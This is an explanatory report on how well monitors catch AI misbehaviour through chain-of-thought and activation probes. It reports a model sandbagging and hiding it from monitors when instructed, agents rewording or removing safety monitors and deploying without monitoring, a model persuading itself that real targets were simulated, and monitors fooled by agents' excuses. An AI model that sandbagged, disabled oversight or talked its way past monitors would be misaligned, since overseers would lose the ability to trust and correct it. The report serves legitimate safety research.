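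To test how the monitor would handle unfamiliar misbehaviour, OpenAI removed the description of each type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions and reran it on examples of that type. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity 3 cases at severity 2 or above, but it rated fewer than half at severity 3. Human reviewers mainly look at transcripts rated 3 or 4, so they would probably not have seen most of these cases. OpenAI says it is building further stages to flag unusual cases with lower ratings for reviewers.

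## GPT-6 Astra and the measured decline in readable reasoning

The GPT-5.5 card reports a monitor's detection rates on models that existed when OpenAI ran the test, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol and then GPT-6 Astra. A developer who applies an old true positive rate to a new model assumes that the new model's reasoning reveals as much as the old model's did. That assumption was wrong for Astra, because OpenAI's measurements show that its reasoning reveals less than Sol's.

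Detection tests need labelled cases of misbehaviour, which are hard to produce, so researchers also track two properties they can measure without such cases. No-CoT capability is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing any reasoning. CoT controllability is how well a model can shape its reasoning text when instructed to. Both affect how much a monitor is likely to find in the text, though measuring them doesn't require running a monitor.

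### Solving problems without writing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, measures no-CoT capability with competition maths problems that the model must answer in a single pass through its layers. AISI then estimates a 50% time horizon, which is the time a person would need to solve problems that the model gets right half the time.

The measure matters for monitoring because a model has to write down only the work that doesn't fit into one pass through its layers. If the whole problem fits, the model can solve it without writing any reasoning for a monitor to read. Leading models probably have around 100 layers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*.

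OpenAI's Astra system card reports that AISI measured a horizon of 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, more than an eightfold rise. AISI warns that some of the problems may have appeared in Astra's training, which would inflate its result. A critical commentary on the release, *astra is hard to monitor*, says that Astra's general capabilities would have suggested a horizon of 5 to 9 minutes. It adds that outsiders cannot easily repeat the measurement because OpenAI does not offer the public a mode without reasoning.

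Even with a horizon of about 30 minutes, a monitor may still catch some plans that would take a person half an hour, because models often write down steps they could have done internally and most sabotage also requires actions that leave traces. Skill at competition maths may also be a poor guide to how well a model can plan an attack on a computer system without writing down its reasoning.

### Controlling the text on request

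In March 2026 OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* together with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about how to write the reasoning, such as using only lowercase, avoiding certain words or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of reasoning texts that follow the instruction. A model that can follow these harmless instructions might also be able to keep incriminating words out of its reasoning.

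The 13 models in the study were bad at controlling their own reasoning. The lowest score was 0.1%, and no model that OpenAI counted as current frontier scored above 15.4%. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a maximum of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model that OpenAI's lower maximum probably excludes. In one example from the article, GPT-5.2 was trying to avoid the word "XOR" but used it, noticed its mistake, and then used it four more times.

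Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control. Control fell as models reasoned for longer, and it fell more than tenfold in one small model, OLMo-3-7B, during reinforcement learning on maths. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the score by at most four percentage points. OpenAI also used an automated search to find prompts that increased control, but the gains mostly disappeared on new kinds of instructions.

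OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but said it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low. It began reporting them in system cards as an early warning. GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first model with such a score, controlled 0.3% of its reasoning texts when they were 10,000 characters long.

The table shows how much both measures had changed by September. The CoT-Control figures cover reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (the units of text a model processes).

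| | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT-Control score (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controllability in AISI's test | – | 48% | 93% |
| No-CoT time horizon (AISI) | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

GPT-5.4's 0.3% is not directly comparable with the other scores, because 10,000 characters is roughly 2,500 tokens of English and longer texts are harder to control. Scores also depend heavily on the test. Sol's score is three times as high in AISI's version as in OpenAI's, but both organisations found a large rise from Sol to Astra.

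CoT-Control measures how well a model follows instructions about the style of its reasoning. Its tasks cover only a few kinds of control, so the results could overstate or understate how well a model would hide important reasoning. OpenAI says a better test would check whether models pursuing their own harmful goals can control their reasoning to avoid detection by a monitor.

### What the monitors caught

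When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model was less monitorable than Sol. The company found Astra less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, even in tests that gave it no incentive to evade a monitor.

Astra's brevity could explain part of the decline, since it solves problems with less text and longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. Brevity cannot explain all of it if Astra is harder to monitor than Sol even when both write the same amount. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths", where full-context monitors see the actions as well as the reasoning.

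The largest measured drop came when OpenAI told the models to do badly on purpose. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, both models lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor then read their reasoning for signs of deliberate failure. When the instructions also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor's true positive rate was nearly 100% for Sol and below 11% for Astra. Merely mentioning the monitor made little difference to Astra's result on this test.

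OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy planted in a closed test environment, which the model rarely did on its own. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack when the prompt did not mention monitoring. It caught substantially fewer when Astra knew about the monitor, because the model wrote much less. A monitor that read the full context still caught every successful attack.

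OpenAI's deployed monitors also see both reasoning and actions, so the decoy result is reassuring for conspicuous attacks. The result for deliberate failure is much less reassuring, because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model could have answered correctly. The first layer of the production monitor caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on WMDP, under any instructions. This weakness therefore predates Astra, and comparing the two models on that monitor would show no decline.

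To test how much reasoning Astra can hide, OpenAI asked it to work secretly on maths problems during an ordinary coding job. The problems take between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved some that Sol had nearly always failed in this setting, but a full-context monitor looking for irrelevant maths detected the work every time. OpenAI infers that the model cannot hide long reasoning inside innocent text, so the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

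*astra is hard to monitor* objects that this limit is looser than it sounds. Someone planning a revolution can use a notebook that the secret police will read, as long as they write down only things like train times. A harmful task may likewise need a lot of written work, none of it incriminating. In the maths test, the written work was itself the forbidden work, and the monitor knew what to look for. The test is therefore good evidence about secret maths but weaker evidence about a sabotage plan whose written steps resemble ordinary engineering.

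OpenAI also asked both models to be more or less monitorable on its impossible coding tasks. Sol's results hardly changed, but the monitor caught Astra's cheating less often when the prompt asked for less monitorability. Asking for more monitorability did not help. A model that can make its reasoning less monitorable could write normally during a test and reveal less in real use, so the developer's measured TPR would be too high.

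All these large drops depend on explicit instructions or on telling the model about the monitor, so they show what Astra can do under pressure, not how often it would do so unprompted. They are still useful because a developer worried about a model working against its monitor needs a TPR for that situation.

### Fewer flags from a less readable model

OpenAI's evidence that Astra is better aligned includes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the company's monitoring flagged higher-severity misaligned behaviour about half as often for Astra as for Sol.

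The number of genuine flags is N × b × TPR, so it can halve because the model misbehaves half as often or because the monitor catches half as large a share of the misbehavior. For example, over a million tasks, a monitor might raise 80 genuine flags on an old model and 40 on its successor. The last two columns show two ways this could happen.

| | Old model | New model behaves better | New model is harder to monitor |
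|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| TPR | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Genuine flags | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Harmful tasks missed | 20 | 10 | 60 |

The developer sees the same 40 flags in either case, but the number of missed tasks differs by a factor of six. *astra is hard to monitor* similarly argues that the decline in monitorability undermines several results in the system card that rely on reading Astra's reasoning.

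Better behavior probably accounts for much of the drop in flags. OpenAI also tested Astra's actions without relying on its reasoning, and found that it respected security boundaries better than Sol did. Monitors that see actions should still catch conspicuous misconduct. But the flag count alone isn't enough to determine how much of the improvement is real. An independent check would require people to examine a random sample of tasks, and if one task in 10,000 were harmful, even a sample of 10,000 would contain only about one harmful task.

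### The causes OpenAI found

On 10 November OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study of what influences the two proxies. It covers pretraining (learning to predict text), architecture, reinforcement learning and training on data written by other models. The models studied range from GPT-5 to Astra, according to Inc. Russia.

The pretraining result concerns perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of n tokens, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

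log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

OpenAI found that models whose base version, before any training to reason, had lower perplexity tend to reason better without writing out their steps. Some architectural changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's ability to control its chain of thought (CoT controllability).

Pretraining exists to reduce perplexity, so a developer can hardly avoid this cause while making better models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that log-perplexity on OpenAI's main evaluation set was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is below 0.8 for some newer models. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the correlation and asks every leading developer to publish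 its perplexities next to its no-CoT time horizons, which would show whether the relationship holds outside OpenAI.

The finding on reinforcement learning conflicts with the March result, in which more of this training made OLMo-3-7B much less able to control its reasoning. Tomek Korbak, who worked on both studies at OpenAI, says in a statement quoted in *astra is hard to monitor* that controllability had risen during reinforcement learning, unlike in previous models. Both results can be correct, because OLMo is a small model and its training covered only maths, but a forecast for Astra based on the March result would have got the direction wrong.

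OpenAI calls the two measures imperfect proxies but concludes that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. However, Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. Sol's results fit this finding. Its CoT-Control score was more than nine times that of GPT-5.5 Thinking, but the monitor still caught nearly all of its sandbagging. At Astra's level of control, the same monitor caught almost none. Detection may drop sharply past a certain level of control rather than decline steadily, although two models are too few to establish that.

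### AISI's evidence from several developers' models

Most of the evidence on Astra comes from the company that built it. AISI offers an outside view in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), which describes how the means of overseeing AI systems might weaken. The paper draws on a literature review, internal analysis and 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, governments, universities and non-profit groups. It is a forecast and contains few measurements of the decline itself.

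AISI has since tracked the properties that make systems monitorable in its pre-deployment tests of frontier models. On 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The May forecast was therefore right about the direction of change but underestimated its speed for some properties.

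AISI staff who tested Astra could generally follow its raw reasoning, but the text was more compressed than that of Sol or GPT-5.5 and contained more unclear phrases. Some of those phrases would probably make sense to a reader with more context. Preliminary evidence also suggested that the reasoning became less readable in the later turns of long tasks, when an agent has had the most time to go wrong.

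Outside testers are further limited because they often get only a summary of the reasoning. In AISI's long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries were missing. A monitor that relies on these summaries would have nothing to read at those steps, even if the underlying reasoning was honest. The developer could fix this without changing the model.

AISI had limited time with Astra and could not finish testing the model as an agent. It concluded that Astra has capabilities that could let it evade monitoring, but it did not test whether the model succeeds and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits are poorly understood.

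### Why Astra writes less

OpenAI says it did not set out to make Astra's reasoning harder to read. Korbak attributed the drop in readability to a jump in intelligence and denied that direct training pressure on the reasoning or architecture changes had caused it. The company describes preserving monitorability as a core goal of its research.

The denial about architecture was a response to a report in The Information, a technology news outlet, that Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique in which a model passes the same text through some of its layers more than once. This lets the model do more work before it writes anything. With enough recurrence, a model could reason at length in numbers that nobody can read. Several safety researchers were alarmed, including Buck Shlegeris, who warned that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively.

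Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered that the depth of computation in the company's current models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the report very bad if true, said the increase seemed minor. But a limit on depth does not show how much the technique contributed. Nobody has published how a model's no-CoT horizon changes with depth, and OpenAI's November study lists some architectural changes among the factors that improve reasoning without text.

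*astra is hard to monitor* attributes much of the decline to better capabilities but argues that something else must have contributed, because Astra is well above the trend of earlier models and apparently nobody predicted a drop this large. It also notes that the decline is concentrated in tests of destructive actions, sabotage and health questions, where a reader might hold the reasoning against the model. It suggests that the pretraining data may now contain many descriptions of developers reading their models' reasoning. This is speculation, and the commentary concedes that capability gains alone could still produce the pattern.

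In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring of reasoning is "progressively diminishing". By his account, models have become smarter without written reasoning and better at manipulating the reasoning they do write. They also work in more complicated settings, where reasoning mixes with messages to people, tool calls and exchanges with other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, which makes it harder to separate training a model's outputs from training its reasoning.

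OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning text of GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models during some reinforcement learning runs, against its own policy. It found no clear reduction in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* broadly agrees. The reviewer says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying those models. The incidents did not affect GPT-5.5, and no published evidence links them to Astra.

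The dispute over the cause matters for forecasting because a developer can undo a training mistake or decline to use an architecture, but if capability itself is the cause, every more capable model will be harder to monitor unless someone finds a remedy. OpenAI prefers the capability explanation, which clears it of blame but implies the worst outlook for monitoring future models.

### Training reasoning to be informative

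One possible remedy appeared in October 2026. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which reading one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With X for the prompt, C for the reasoning, Y for the output and H for uncertainty, the standard definition is:

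I(C; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C)

If a model answers a question yes half the time and no half the time, a reader who sees only the question has one bit of uncertainty about the answer. The mutual information between the reasoning and the answer is one bit if the reasoning always shows which answer is coming, and zero if the reasoning looks the same before either answer.

The training uses no labelled misbehaviour and no monitor, so it does not reward the model for satisfying one. The researchers first made the reasoning of three models harder to monitor, by compressing it, by training the model against a monitor, or by training it on synthetic documents. The method then improved monitorability in all three. In models they had not degraded, the training helped both reasoning monitors and probes predict unsafe responses and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

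These results are evidence that monitorability can rise as well as fall. But they come from small models and benchmarks, and the researchers knew what had damaged the three degraded models, whereas there is no agreement on what caused Astra's decline. It is also unclear whether the benefit would survive further reinforcement learning at the scale of a leading model.

The objective is also limited because reasoning that simply states the answer contains all the information about the output that mutual information can measure, without explaining why the model chose that answer. Such text would help a monitor detect a harmful response, but in a check for sandbagging it might show only that the model was about to answer B.

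### How long a risk estimate lasts

An estimate of residual risk uses the TPR for a particular model and monitor, and a small fall in the TPR can cause a large rise in misses. At a TPR of 95%, a monitor misses 5 harmful tasks in 100. If the TPR for the next model is 80%, the monitor misses 20 in 100, four times as many, although the TPR fell by only about a sixth.

Suppose a developer decides to accept at most 40 missed harmful tasks in a period when the agent carries out a million tasks, 100 of them harmful. With a TPR of 80%, the monitor misses 20. If the TPR falls by ten points with each release, the number missed reaches 40 after two releases. Doubling the agent's workload while the TPR stays at 80% would also bring it to 40. Severity can change as well. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, points out that the risk from a fixed amount of misalignment grows with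 a model's capabilities.

In the sandbagging test, the TPR fell from nearly 100% to below 11% in a single release, a drop that a safety margin of ten or twenty points would not have covered. Developers therefore should not count on a steady decline, which would at least let them plan. They have to measure the TPR again for each new model and after any training that might change how the model reasons. They also need to recheck activation probes after a model update.

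The two proxies, controllability and perplexity, can help a developer decide when a retest is urgent. Controllability rose from 1.7% to 16.1% with Sol, before the monitor's performance on sandbagging fell to 11%. That rise would have given a developer reason to test the next model with particular care, but no reason to expect a result that low. Perplexity could give an even earlier warning, because a developer can measure it before teaching the model to reason.

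Developers could also agree in advance on when to stop. OpenAI says in the Astra card that it will not accept further degradation "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour generalises, but it does not give a number for the limit. Free Press Journal reports that in November Pachocki proposed that leading developers commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not pass a limit until their ability to monitor AI systems had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to reasoning monitors. His proposal does not require converting perplexity into expected harm, which nobody yet knows how to do.

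Until a developer retests, the old TPR is probably too optimistic for the new model, unless the monitor has improved. It might serve as a best case, but the decision also requires a worst case, which neither the old TPR nor the proxies can provide.

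## A monitor that missed more violations when it could read the reasoning

A stronger monitor might make up for reasoning that reveals less, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released after GPT-6 Astra, seems a natural candidate. In a simulated security setting with no real systems, AISI had it review records of runs in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. According to Exame's discussion of OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model failed to flag 19% of these records when it was given only the actions and 51% when it was also given the full reasoning.

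The set-up is close to what AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes as typical, where one frontier agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and reasoning. The result differs from OpenAI's own earlier tests, in which monitors usually did better when they could read the reasoning.

### What the two percentages leave out

Exame reports that the card gives neither the number of records nor an explanation for the result. Without that number, nobody can calculate how uncertain the rates are. The table shows 95% intervals for two invented sample sizes. The last column assumes a separate set of records for each condition.

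| Violations in each condition (illustrative) | Actions only, 19% missed | Actions and reasoning, 51% missed | Increase in misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11% to 32% | 38% to 64% | 14 to 50 points |
| 500 | 16% to 23% | 47% to 55% | 26 to 38 points |

Even with only 50 violations, the increase would be unlikely to be due to chance. If AISI used the same records in both conditions and scored each one once, it must have had at least 37 violations, because no smaller number gives both 19% and 51% after rounding. The monitor therefore probably did miss more violations when it could read the reasoning, but the size of the increase is uncertain. With 50 violations, it could be anywhere from 14 to 50 extra misses per 100 harmful tasks.

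These intervals also assume that the records are independent. If AISI ran ten scenarios 50 times each, a developer might learn little more from the 500 records than from ten, because a monitor that misjudges a scenario once will probably misjudge it again.

Exame gives only miss rates, so the effect on false alarms is also unclear. The reasoning may have made the monitor less likely to flag any record, harmful or harmless. On OpenAI's g-mean² score, the monitor with the reasoning could score higher only if the action-only monitor wrongly flagged about 40% of harmless records or more. But a developer who pays for false alarms could prefer the monitor with the reasoning even if the action-only monitor's false-positive rate were much lower. Suppose the reasoning cut that rate from 1% to 0.1%. In a million tasks with 100 harmful ones, this would avoid about 9,000 false alarms but miss 32 more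 harmful tasks. At $10 per false alarm, the monitor with the reasoning would be the better choice if a missed harmful task cost less than about $2,800 on average.

### Why more text could lead to more misses

Access to the reasoning could not make an ideal monitor worse, because it could ignore the reasoning and judge the actions alone. So if the false positive rate was the same with and without the reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra missed more violations because of how it used the reasoning.

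The agent's reasoning may have persuaded the monitor that the violations were allowed. An agent that breaks a rule often writes down why the rule doesn't apply, and a monitor that sees only the action never reads that argument. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes a case from OpenAI's internal work. A GPT-6 Astra agent had been told by another agent never to disable a safety monitor. When the Astra agent passed the job to a subagent, it weakened the requirement to "as appropriate", and both agents then took this as permission to remove the monitor. Someone reading only the code change would see that the monitor was gone, but not the apparent permission in the agents' reasoning.

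AISI found a more systematic bias in Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. When the researchers gave the model evidence that its targets were real people, it wrongly concluded that they were simulated and continued its attack. It never mistook simulated targets for real people. Honest confusion should produce errors in both directions, so the pattern suggests that the model was reasoning towards the answer that let it continue. A monitor that reads one record at a time sees only one mistake, which may look innocent.

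Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, warn that biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the agent isn't trying to deceive it. In AISI's simulation, one possible excuse for a violation was that nothing was real. Exame reports that in one test, six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts, depending on the model. In the episodes OpenAI analysed from real use of Codex, its coding agent, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. If GPT-6 Astra wrote that it was probably in a test, and the monitor accepted this as a reason not to flag the violation, the 51% would overstate how often the monitor misses violations in real use. No published analysis of the records confirms or rules this out.

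The Science News article *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research into a different situation, in which the best evidence of misbehaviour is in the agent's reasoning and monitors can miss it. In AISI's simulation, the monitor caught 81% of the violations from the actions alone. AISI's result is in a way more worrying, because the monitor had good evidence and apparently gave it less weight when it could also read the reasoning.

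The monitor may also have missed more violations because the reasoning buried the suspicious actions in a lot of harmless text. GPT-6 Astra writes less than its predecessor, which is slight evidence against this explanation, but an agent can still produce a lot of text over a long task.

Exame also mentions AISI's concern that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. A shared blind spot can't by itself explain the increase in missed violations, because GPT-6.2 Astra was related to the agent in both conditions. The blind spot would have to affect how the monitor responds to the reasoning, for example if the monitor accepts an argument because it would have made the same one itself.

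A definition in *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) could help separate these explanations. Under this definition, a hint motivates a model's answer if the model would probably have answered differently without it. A tester could apply the same idea to the monitor by asking whether it would have flagged a record if a particular passage had been missing. The table gives three such tests. Each compares the monitor's miss rate with its miss rate on the actions alone, and the cells show whether misses should still increase substantially.

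| What the monitor receives besides the actions | If any monitor would believe the excuse | If only a related model would | If length is the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text as long as the reasoning | No | No | Yes |
| The reasoning, with excuses replaced by neutral text | No | No | Yes |
| The full reasoning, read by another developer's model | Yes | No | Yes |

A mixture of causes would give results in between. The tester should also run harmless records through every version to find out whether the monitor has become worse at distinguishing them from violations or has only raised its threshold for an alarm.

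### Safeguards that fail together

While the cause remains unknown, a developer could run the monitor twice, once on the actions alone and once with the reasoning, and raise an alarm if either run flags the task. The pair would miss at most 19% of the violations in AISI's test, because the action-only run catches the rest. If the two runs' misses were independent, the pair would miss only about 10% (0.19 × 0.51). But both runs use the same model and read the same actions, so they will probably miss many of the same violations. If the run with the reasoning catches none of the violations that the action-only run misses, the pair still misses 19%, and the added run only increases computing and false alarms.

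Safeguards have correlated failures when they miss the same cases more often than chance would give. If two monitors each miss 10% of violations and their misses are independent, they jointly miss 1%. If they miss exactly the same cases, they jointly miss 10%. For miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation ρ between the misses, the joint rate is:

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

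If two monitors each miss 10% of violations, the share that both miss is 1% + 9% × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles this joint miss rate, from 1% to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%.

Using a monitor from another developer may reduce the correlation between the monitors' misses but is unlikely to remove it, because some violations are hard for any monitor to detect. Suppose 90% of violations are easy to detect and 10% are hard, and each of two monitors misses 2% of the easy ones and 82% of the hard ones. Each monitor then misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both monitors miss about 6.8% of violations, nearly seven times the 1% expected from multiplying their overall miss rates.

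To find the joint miss rate, a developer has to run both monitors on the same known violations and count the cases that both miss. Separate tests of each monitor can't provide this rate, however large they are. Even if the developer found no joint misses, they would need to have tested about 300 violations to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%.

This affects how much a developer can rely on several layers of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's approach as defence in depth, in which other layers help to prevent or limit the harm if one fails. It does not multiply the layers' failure rates, and the layers differ in kind. A sandbox that cuts off the internet still works when an agent's excuse misleads a monitor, so it should add more protection than a second language model reading the same text. But a single cause can defeat two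 layers. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has seen several cases in which an agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off. The same act was both the misconduct and the loss of monitoring, so a risk calculation can't treat them as independent.

### OpenAI's limit on AISI's monitors

Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning. This restriction limited AISI's ability to test for shared blind spots, and AISI says it made its evaluations less effective and less comparable.

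Both complaints are reasonable. Using a monitor from another model family is the most direct way to find out whether GPT-6.2 Astra accepted GPT-6 Astra's arguments too readily, and such a monitor might also have caught more of the violations. AISI also tests models from several developers. If it has to use an OpenAI monitor for OpenAI's agents but can use a different one for Anthropic's, a difference in miss rates could come from the agents or from the monitors, which makes the agents harder to compare.

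Exame gives no reason for OpenAI's request. Davies and Bearman describe two general reasons why developers guard raw reasoning: a competitor could train its own models on the text, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. The first concern might apply if AISI sent OpenAI's reasoning to a rival's model. OpenAI says in the GPT-6.2 card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that it has strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation (training a model on another model's output). But nothing published connects this to the limit on AISI. AISI could avoid sending the text to a competitor by running an open-weight monitor on its own computers, but a rule that allowed only OpenAI's models would exclude that option too.

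### When reading the reasoning helps

The result from AISI's simulation can't hold for GPT-6 Astra's reasoning in general, because in OpenAI's decoy test, a monitor that saw both the model's reasoning and its actions caught every successful attack. thezvi also notes that, in the tests on the GPT-6.2 card, monitors that saw both could still catch particular sabotage or escape attempts.

Monitoring actions alone is not reliably better. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in another AISI simulation, 45% of the sandbox escapes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without triggering an action-only monitor. The 19% miss rate for GPT-6 Astra is therefore weak evidence of how well the same approach would work on another agent and task.

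One plausible explanation for the mixed results is that reasoning helps most when the action is ambiguous and the reasoning reveals its purpose. A program that passes its tests may look fine until the monitor reads that the agent set out to cheat. When the action already looks wrong, the reasoning adds less information and may be more likely to lead the monitor to excuse the action. A tester could check this by having people rate how suspicious each action looks without the reasoning, then comparing how much the miss rate changes for obvious and ambiguous violations when the monitor can read the reasoning.

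Davies and Bearman recommend that developers report how well a monitor detects each type of threat when it sees actions only, reasoning only and both, including in a scenario with biased reasoning. They also want an overall score for how much the reasoning helps, but that score can be positive even when the reasoning makes detection much worse in one scenario. If reading the reasoning raises the TPR by 5 points in nine scenarios and lowers it by 32 in a tenth, the average still rises by 1.3 points. A developer mainly worried about the tenth scenario would do better to leave the reasoning out of that monitor's input.

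Measuring each combination of task, monitor and agent separately quickly becomes a lot of work. With five threats, three monitors and two agents, there are 30 combinations, and each needs its own set of known violations. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests, so neither the 19% nor the 51% can be used as the miss rate when GPT-6.2 Astra is the agent.

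## Google's activation probes for Gemini

A probe does arithmetic on activations that the monitored model has already computed, so it needs very little extra compute. It doesn't process an agent's arguments, so an excuse can't sway its result the way it can sway a language-model monitor's. Google has put probes into Gemini, and Anthropic has run one on Claude's real traffic. Both companies use them to detect people who want help with attacks, which is easier than detecting a model that deceives its developer.

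### How a probe produces an alarm

To build a probe, researchers collect texts labelled harmful or harmless and run them through the model. At a chosen layer, the model computes a list of activations, a, for each token. A linear probe has a weight for each activation and gives the token a score:

score = w·a + b

The dot product w·a multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results, and b shifts the total up or down. In a toy model with two activations per token, let w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A token with activations (3, 1) then scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 − 1 = 4. Real models have thousands of activations per token. Training the probe adjusts w and b until harmful texts tend to score high and harmless ones low, and leaves the model unchanged.

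The probe then combines the scores of all tokens and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose it takes the average and the threshold is 0. A harmful passage of 50 tokens scores 4 on every token, and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 1.5, so the probe raises an alarm. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is −0.975, close to the −1 of an entirely harmless prompt.

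Taking the maximum would catch the passage in a prompt of any length, but a longer prompt also has more harmless tokens that could score high by accident. If each harmless token independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold, the probe wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless prompts with 100 tokens, 9.5% of those with 10,000 tokens, and nearly all of those with 900,000 tokens.

A compromise is to average the token scores over short windows and take the highest average. With ten-token windows, a window containing one stray token that scores 4 and nine that score −1 averages −0.5 and raises no alarm, while a window inside the harmful passage still averages 4.

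### The attacks and the test data

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes meant to detect when a user asks Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. These requests are hard to separate from legitimate ones because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions. A student might also ask how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. The researchers call such harmless security questions "hard negatives". The probes read the model's activations on the prompt, at a layer halfway through the model, and do not examine the response.

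The training set has only 3,175 examples. It includes 41 attacks spread over several turns of conversation but no long prompts. The researchers deliberately made the test data different. They created long prompts by surrounding short requests with code from public repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The test data also include conversations that gradually turn malicious, known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories.

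The researchers chose each probe's threshold on separate data by minimising a weighted average of its error rates. False-alarm rates on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, miss rates 5, and false-alarm rates on hard negatives 2. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as ten points of misses on a set of attacks. The weights came from the researchers' priorities rather than from measured consequences of the errors.

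### Longer inputs and other shifts

The table gives results for five probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google prompted to classify the same texts. The last column is the weighted error over all the test sets, including some not shown.

| | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks | Weighted error |
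|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 3.53% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 2.38% |
| Attention, highest window | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 2.64% |
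| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 2.04% |

The two linear probes had the same problem as the toy example, on a large scale. The averaging probe missed nearly every long attack. The probe that takes the highest moving average missed 1.73% of them, but it wrongly flagged 13.55% of ordinary long prompts and 75.41% of harmless conversations about security.

An attention probe first transforms the activations with a small neural network and then learns how much weight to give each token. It still missed 87.88% of long attacks, presumably because hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens outweigh a short passage even if each has little weight. Training it on long prompts solved this but took 22 times the resources. The design that Google selected for further experiments instead applies the attention weights within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result. It did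 nearly as well as the attention probe trained on long prompts, without being trained on any itself.

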